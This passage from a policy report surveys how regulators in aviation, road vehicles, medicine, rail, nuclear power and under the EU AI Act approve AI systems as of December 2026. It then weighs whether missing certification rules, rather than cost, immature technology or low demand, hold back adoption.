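A broader UN regulation would cover automated driving in general, not just on motorways. The UN working party on automated vehicles approved a draft in January 2026 and sent it to the forum that adopts vehicle regulations for a vote in June. The draft combines an audit of the company's safety management with a safety case, tests, and monitoring in service. Governments have six months to object to a newly adopted UN regulation before it takes effect, so this one could not apply before 2027 if adopted in June.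 The governments also drafted a parallel text for countries that use self-certification, including the United States. Those countries would still have to put it into their own law.

In 2022, without waiting for the UN, the European Union set out a procedure for approving some fully automated vehicles in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. The procedure at first covered only small series, which for passenger cars meant up to 1,500 vehicles of a type per year. The United States requires no equivalent federal approval.

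### Medical devices

American law sorts medical devices by risk, and most software that analyses scans needs the FDA's authorisation before sale. The manufacturer usually applies through the 510(k) procedure, by showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For software that detects bleeding in brain scans, the manufacturer would typically fix the model so that it no longer changes, test it on scans that its developers hadn't used, and compare the results with experts' readings. If no suitable earlier device exists, the manufacturer of a low- or moderate-risk device can use another procedure. The highest-risk devices need a full review of their own.

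The FDA routinely authorises trained models that do a narrow task. Dabek and colleagues counted 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or about five a week. Medicine is therefore the clearest case of a field where an authority requires approval and regularly grants it to learned components. Authorisation doesn't mean that a device fails nearly as rarely as aviation requires, because the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks. A scan reader that misses 5% of bleeds may still help if doctors alone would miss more.

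Whether the FDA has authorised a device built on a generative model depends partly on what counts as generative. The agency has cleared neural networks that turn MRI scans into synthetic CT images for planning radiotherapy. These networks generate images, but for one fixed purpose, and engineers can compare each image with a real CT scan of the same patient.

A chatbot is much harder to assess because patients can ask it anything. In 2024 the FDA said that it had authorised no device powered by a large language model. In November 2025 it told its digital health advisers that it had authorised no generative AI device for mental health. Neither statement covers late 2026, but the agency was still asking basic questions about how to evaluate such devices in its August 2026 discussion paper. A manufacturer can apply through the usual procedures, but the FDA has not settled on a general method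 for judging an open-ended language model.

Some American medical software needs no authorisation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that makes recommendations to health professionals can fall outside the definition of a medical device if it doesn't analyse images or signals and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations. An assistant that suggests a drug and displays the relevant guideline might qualify. The law relies on the doctor being able to check the recommendation, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that this is a weak safeguard.

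The European Union's Medical Device Regulation places most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. Manufacturers of this software need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. Notified bodies routinely assess frozen models but have been reluctant to certify models that keep learning in use.

In 2025 a German company obtained European class IIb certification for Prof. Valmed, an assistant based on a language model that helps doctors find and apply medical information. It searches a collection of checked documents to support its answers, which makes its task narrower than a general chatbot's. The certificate shows that a notified body can accept a device that contains a language model, but other notified bodies don't have to accept the same evidence for a different device.

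### Rail and nuclear power

Rail vehicles and signalling in the European Union need authorisation before they enter service. Under the EU's common safety method, a company that makes a significant change can justify it by following recognised standards, by comparing it with a similar system already in use, or by estimating the risk directly. An independent body assesses the work. The first two options are difficult for a trained obstacle detector that watches the track in place of the driver, because the established software standards are written for software with specified behaviour and there are few comparable systems. If the company estimates the risk directly, the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour where a technical failure could directly cause a catastrophe, and testing alone can't demonstrate a rate that low. The target can be less strict for a detector that only advises the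 driver. Rail companies therefore need approval to use AI in a safety function, but there is no generally accepted way to get it for a highly critical trained component.

Nuclear plants are in much the same position. A plant in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires the behaviour of protection systems, such as those that shut down a reactor, to be predictable and independently verified. In September 2024 the American, British and Canadian regulators published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications, but these don't provide an accepted method for putting a neural network in a protection system. Plants can use AI elsewhere far more easily. Operators may make some changes without prior approval if they first show that the changes don't affect the safety analysis in specified ways. The Diablo Canyon plant in California, for instance, has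 introduced generative AI to help staff search technical documents, and the software has no control over the reactor.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies across industries. It prohibits a few uses of AI and places its heaviest safety duties on systems that it classes as "high-risk". A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent assessment under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I of the Act. It can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, which includes safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity.

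The provider, usually the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, has to do the following:

- manage risks throughout the system's life
- use suitable data for training and testing, and examine them for possible bias
- keep technical documentation, and design the system to record events automatically
- give users instructions that include the system's limits
- design it so that people can oversee it effectively
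- achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

None of these duties requires a system to always give the same output for the same input. A language model that varies its wording could comply if the provider showed that its accuracy was appropriate and stayed consistent. The article on human oversight also requires the provider to enable supervisors to stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system, which it calls automation bias.

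Who checks compliance with the EU AI Act depends on the product. If the AI is part of a medical device that a notified body must assess, that body also checks the Act's requirements. For most uses in Annex III, the provider assesses its own system, signs a declaration of conformity and registers the system. A company selling AI that controls the pressure in a city's water pipes would therefore have to meet the high-risk requirements, but no outside body would have to certify the software before use. Some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body, particularly if the provider hasn't fully applied recognised standards.

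The AI Act leaves approval of aircraft, cars and trains to the existing sector laws and doesn't apply its high-risk duties to them directly. For aviation, Article 108 amends the main law, Regulation 2018/1139, as EASA explains in its paper for Asia-Pacific authorities. When the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take account of the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to this obligation. An avionics company will therefore have to satisfy EASA's version of the Act's requirements and won't need a separate certificate under the Act.

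The wording "take account of" gives EASA some freedom, for example to turn the Act's general requirement for human oversight into detailed ones for cockpits. It also means that the approval method for aircraft still depends on the specifications and field-by-field rules EASA is writing, since the Act didn't create a method when it became law.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start at different times. In 2026 the EU postponed the main high-risk duties, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

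| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on suppliers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The AI Act's main high-risk duties have been postponed, so no provider has to meet them yet in December 2026. Medical devices still need certification under their own regulation, and aircraft still have to meet every requirement of aviation law.

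Since August 2025, suppliers of new general-purpose models have had to provide documentation of the models' capabilities and limits to companies that build on them, with an exception for some open-source models. This might help the maker of a cockpit assistant choose a model, but it falls well short of the training records that learning assurance requires.

### Legal positions in December 2026

The table sorts the main cases into the three legal positions. "Case by case" means an applicant can seek approval but has to agree on the method with the authority.

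| AI system | Approval required before use? | Accepted method? |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network in an aircraft, level C or D, EU | Yes | Case by case |
| Neural network in an aircraft, level D, US | Yes | Case by case, with one agreed for Collins |
| Neural network in an aircraft, level A or B | Yes | No, and EASA initially excludes it |
| ACAS Xa collision avoidance | Yes | Yes, for its standardised table |
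| Language model built into a cockpit | Yes | No general method |
| Self-driving software in a conventional car, US | No federal approval, though some states require permits | Not applicable |
| Automated lane keeping under UN Regulation 157 | Yes | Yes |
| Fully automated vehicle, EU | Yes | Yes, within the limits of the EU procedure |
| Frozen medical model with a narrow task, US or EU | Usually | Yes |
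| Open-ended medical chatbot that counts as a device, US | Usually | No general method |
| Advice that a doctor can independently review, US | No, if it meets the legal conditions | Not applicable |
| Trained component in a highly critical rail function, EU | Yes | No general method |
| Neural network in a reactor protection system, US | Yes | No general method |
| AI safety component in a water or electricity network, EU | No outside approval under the AI Act | Self-assessment from December 2027 |

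## Whether missing certification rules hold back adoption

People who expect AI to take on more safety-critical work often blame missing certification rules for the delay. Their argument has four steps:

1. Operators won't deploy uncertified AI in critical functions.
2. No authority has an accepted method for certifying AI whose outputs vary.
3. Mandatory certification would lead to such a method.
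4. Once the method existed, operators would adopt the AI.

In aviation, the first step is hard to test because airlines can't legally fly passengers with unapproved equipment, whatever they prefer. Developers' plans and the use of AI in less regulated fields give better evidence.

### A company waiting for its certificate

Daedalean, a Swiss company, makes a camera system that uses neural networks to spot other aircraft and guide landings. Its chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, called certification "the big unsolved debate in aviation" in an interview for *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025). He said the company could start approaching more aircraft manufacturers once it had a certificate. This suggests that the lack of approval was delaying sales, which supports the argument that missing certification rules hold back adoption.

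But Gouverneur also said that Daedalean had already worked out a method with both EASA and the FAA. A Daedalean roadmap dates the FAA's issue paper and EASA's certification review item to April 2022 and schedules level C certification of traffic detection for 2023. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later gave early 2025 as the expected date, and by August 2025 Gouverneur was aiming for the end of that year. EASA's September 2026 summary of its AI work still mentions no approved product.

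The company spent more than three years on the project after both authorities had set terms for its specific case. Part of that work was flying aircraft over Europe and the United States to collect images of deserts, mountains and other terrain. It isn't clear how much of the delay came from gathering evidence and how much from the authorities' reviews. A new law requiring certification would have shortened neither, because certification was already required by law.

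The roadmap also included an upgrade to level B in 2024, which would let the system land the aircraft in an emergency. EASA's initial policy excludes AI at that level, so in this case a rule does hold back adoption.

Slow civil approval may also push development elsewhere. Gouverneur described uncrewed aircraft and uncertified military markets as "excellent proving grounds". The defence and aerospace company Destinus has since bought Daedalean. Aerospace Testing International reports that civil work will continue. Destinus expects the purchase to speed up defence uses such as target-seeking for interceptors and cruise missiles.

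Others in the industry don't think certification is the obstacle. Evans (2025), in *Certifying the Future*, reports on a panel of aviation companies and concludes that certification is the way to introduce AI safely and isn't stopping it. One panellist, Jon Damush of the avionics company uAvionix, called a recurring phrase in American aviation rules, "in a manner acceptable to the Administrator", a "skeleton key", because it lets an applicant who can demonstrate safety get new technology approved. But he warned that regulators would constrain innovation if they relied only on physical tests and didn't accept more evidence from simulation. The rules may let an applicant propose any method, but they don't specify how much evidence is enough. Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace said that his company worked with the FAA for over a year on its deliberately modest cruise-level function.

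### The standard that keeps slipping

ED-324, the joint standard for machine learning in aviation, was supposed to spare applicants some of that negotiation, but it is still unpublished and its target date has slipped by a year. In mid-2025, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the target as the end of 2025. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, gave June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave the third quarter of 2026. The working group's page now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the standard as a draft, with the group's next meeting on 7 December.

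SAE's first ballot on the draft standard produced about 1,800 comments, which the group would need 900 hours to discuss at half an hour each. EUROCAE's later consultation, which opened in August 2025, also drew extensive comments. After publication, EUROCAE still plans to issue the supporting information and worked examples in mid-2027, and the authorities must recognise the standard before it becomes an accepted means of compliance.

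The delay in publishing ED-324 matters to a company with a camera system at level C, but makes little difference to one with a language model, because the first issue covers only supervised learning and models that don't change in service. Although EUROCAE describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", the products closest to approval give repeatable outputs. Ford described a frozen model as "Same input, same output every time." The second step of the argument is true of a cockpit assistant that samples its answers, but publishing ED-324 on time would not have changed that.

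Small companies face a different problem with the existing standards. EUROCAE reports that start-ups, particularly drone makers, find DO-178C dense and struggle to turn its objectives into engineering tasks. A method they have the resources to follow may help them more than another requirement would. EUROCAE has a separate group working on a simpler software standard for lower-risk aircraft, and this standard would also cover AI.

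### Adoption where no prior approval is needed

Some operators already use uncertified AI in critical functions. Driverless taxis in the United States need no federal approval, only permits in some states. Waymo said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas, after about 15 million rides in 2025.

Waymo's cars were carrying paying passengers long before they could have driven enough miles to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. Showing that would take 275 million miles without a fatality, and by September 2025 the cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver.

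Doctors have also adopted AI without waiting for certification. OpenEvidence, a language-model service that answers clinical questions and cites medical literature, counted about 18 million consultations by American health professionals in December 2025. The company offers it without FDA authorisation. A wrong answer about a drug dose can kill a patient, although the tool is less critical than a car's driving software because the doctor still makes the decision.

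The American Medical Association surveyed nearly 1,200 physicians in 2024 and found that 66% used some form of AI in their work, up from 38% a year earlier. Many of those uses, such as writing up notes, carry little risk. Asked which regulatory action would most increase their trust in AI tools, 47% ranked more oversight first. AI use grew without that oversight, so many doctors evidently want it but don't wait for it. Their answer therefore doesn't show that missing rules hold back adoption.

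The first step of the argument is therefore false as a general claim. Operators do deploy uncertified AI in critical functions if it is legal and they expect a benefit. This does not show whether they are right to do so.

### Mandates without a method

Aviation is also the clearest evidence against the third step. Aircraft equipment has required certification for decades, yet neither EASA nor the FAA has a general method for certifying a language model in the cockpit. Requiring certification amounts to a ban if nobody knows how to comply. If Congress required federal approval for driverless taxis before any agency had an agreed test, Waymo would have to stop its service until one existed, unless it got an exemption.

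A mandate can still put pressure on regulators, as the EU AI Act did on EASA. But the Act's duties for high-risk systems had to wait for technical standards that weren't ready. Even after lawmakers set a date for a rule, engineers have to work out which tests would show that a system complies.

The *Aviation Innovation and Global Competitiveness Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in February, would require the FAA to publish expected timelines for its responses to applicants and to turn means of compliance that have become stable in issue papers into published policy. The bill doesn't mention AI, but it could spare AI developers some of the case-by-case negotiation. The benefit might come slowly, because the FAA would need more than Collins's single project before it could call a method for neural networks stable. The FAA would also face no legal consequences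 for missing a timeline, because the bill rules out judicial review.

### Approval without adoption

Even where an accepted certification method exists, customers may not want the product. Mercedes-Benz got approval for Drive Pilot, its automated lane-keeping system, in December 2021. In January 2026 the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported that the company was leaving the system out of its updated S-Class because demand was low and development costs were high. Drive Pilot worked only on motorways and in limited conditions, so drivers got little for the price. Waymo, meanwhile, was expanding without comparable federal approval. The two products differ in many ways, but the comparison shows that usefulness can matter more to adoption than certification.

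In a 2023 study, Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion American medical insurance claims, from 2018 to mid-2023, for procedures that use AI devices. Only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and diagnosing diabetic eye disease, had more than 10,000 claims, although the FDA had authorised hundreds of AI devices by then. Claims understate use, because a hospital can run AI software without billing for it separately. Still, most authorised devices had not become a routine paid service, and the method of approval can't explain that, because these devices had already been approved.

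### What else could be missing

An aviation authority can reject a cockpit assistant, but it can't make the supplier of the underlying model open its training records. The supplier has little commercial reason to volunteer them, because one airline would add little to its traffic. An airline with 500 aircraft, each making four flights a day with five questions per flight, would send the model 10,000 questions a day. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day, or about 29,000 a second. For language models, the lack of access to training records seems more serious than the lack of a mandate, because an applicant without the records could not meet the data requirements of any rule modelled on learning assurance.

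A shortage of competent assessors would slow approvals under any rules, and stricter rules would give the existing assessors more to do. In its advice to Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA leaves open what expertise and test evidence an authority needs, and which parts of an application it should pass to an independent assessor. It also suggests that authorities set up a group that combines knowledge of safety, data, law and human factors, advice that would be unnecessary if most already had one.

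**Agreement between authorities.** Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if the FAA and EASA don't agree on a common process, the cost of certifying everything twice would probably rule out machine learning in aircraft. Suppose a runway detector would earn its maker €12 million before the cost of approval, and each authority's evidence costs €8 million. The maker would gain €4 million with one approval but lose €4 million with two. This convincingly explains slow adoption in low-criticality products, whose makers may know how to produce the evidence but can't afford to produce it in two forms. The extra cost is real, even though the three engineers work for manufacturers that would save money under a common process.

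Insurers may not need a certificate if they have enough claims to study. The reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims over 25.3 million miles of Waymo's driving with those of human drivers, and found that Waymo had 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Waymo took part in the research. Insurers are more cautious about AI with no such record. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from some business policies.

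Aviation has no comparable data because it has hardly any AI in service, and AI is unlikely to enter critical service until there is more evidence. Low-criticality uses can start to provide that evidence, but only for similar functions.

Approval can reduce a manufacturer's legal risk. Under the US Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, full premarket approval from the FDA protects makers of the highest-risk medical devices from many lawsuits under state law. The 510(k) route, which most AI devices take, generally gives no such protection.

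Certification also leaves open who may make a decision. In the World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026), Eding Yi, an academic adviser at the University of Hong Kong, describes a thunderstorm blocking an air taxi's route as communications worsen. Yi argues that someone must settle in advance whether the software, a remote operator or air traffic control may choose the new route. An operator could have fully certified software and still not know who would have to answer for the software's choice.

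Some AI may not be good enough yet for safety-critical use. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026), which covers the main barriers to using AI in spacecraft and new kinds of aircraft, calls for representative data, measures of uncertainty, tests in unfamiliar conditions and a deterministic fallback. These engineering problems would remain even if the law changed. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, similarly predicts that the more advanced uses will depend on breakthroughs in verification.

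Companies and air forces also choose to limit how much they rely on AI. Evans reports that Joby Aviation, which is developing air taxis, uses machine learning for only three functions in its autonomy software: navigation without satellites, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. Joby's Jean-Guillaume Durand said that classical methods handle everything else, and that machine learning performs better where the aircraft has to recognise what it sees. The US Air Force doesn't need the FAA's permission to fly the X-62A, but it still puts a safety pilot on board when AI is flying.

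For the most critical functions, the most likely explanation for limited adoption is that the technology isn't ready. Nobody has shown that a neural network alone can meet aviation's targets for levels A and B. An authority that refuses to certify such a network is protecting passengers, so it would be misleading to say that certification is holding back adoption.

### Rules first or applications first

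Those who want binding rules first can point out that voluntary caution puts a company at a disadvantage. If two companies build similar systems and one spends an extra year testing for rare failures, the other gets the customers during that year unless both must meet the same requirement. Pedestrians and patients also bear risks they never agreed to, and a regulator's power to order a recall after an accident does little for those already hurt. EASA's standards-first approach is closest to this position.

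Regulators who write detailed rules before they have seen many real systems may require the wrong evidence and then take years to correct the mistake. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* warns that regulators who move too quickly could create regional rules that nobody can reconcile afterwards. The association represents American manufacturers, which have an interest in lighter regulation, but EASA's own authors also say that no single model should be copied unchanged. A regulator can reduce the danger by making the safety goal binding early and leaving the test methods in guidance, which is easier to revise.

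The association would prefer regulators to start by approving low-risk uses, and to add rules only where they find a gap. On the panel that Evans describes, Wes Ryan of Northrop Grumman, who spent 20 years at the FAA, contrasted regulating every possibility in advance with building on concrete examples. He added that glass cockpits and satellite navigation also faced uncertainty until someone certified the first of each. A real application forces both sides to decide what counts as enough data for a particular function, which is hard to do in the abstract.

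Regulators learn most about the easiest cases when they negotiate certification case by case. Ten more projects like Collins's cruise-level function would still not give the FAA a method for certifying a camera system that steers an aircraft. These negotiations also favour large companies, which can afford a year of meetings with the regulator. Publishing the agreed methods would help smaller companies, though a company that paid to develop a method may not want its competitors to have it.

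Some critics worry more about weak certificates than about delay. In a 2022 paper for the German Marshall Fund, an American policy institute, Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned of "audit washing", in which a weak audit gives false assurance about a system. In a cockpit, that assurance could make the crew less careful. Suppose an uncertified assistant gives one wrong answer in 1,000 and crews miss 20% of the errors. Then 20 errors per 100,000 answers go uncorrected. If certification halves the error rate, but crews who trust the certificate miss 50% of the errors, 25 go uncorrected even though the assistant is more accurate.

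However, withholding certificates doesn't stop people from trusting AI, as the doctors who use unauthorised tools show. A fluent answer can be persuasive without official approval, and an uncertified product may come with no independent evidence. The better remedy is a certificate that states exactly what the assessors tested. It could say, for example, that the assistant is approved to find checklists for one type of aircraft, that crews missed 4 of 100 planted errors in the simulator, and that nobody has assessed its explanations.
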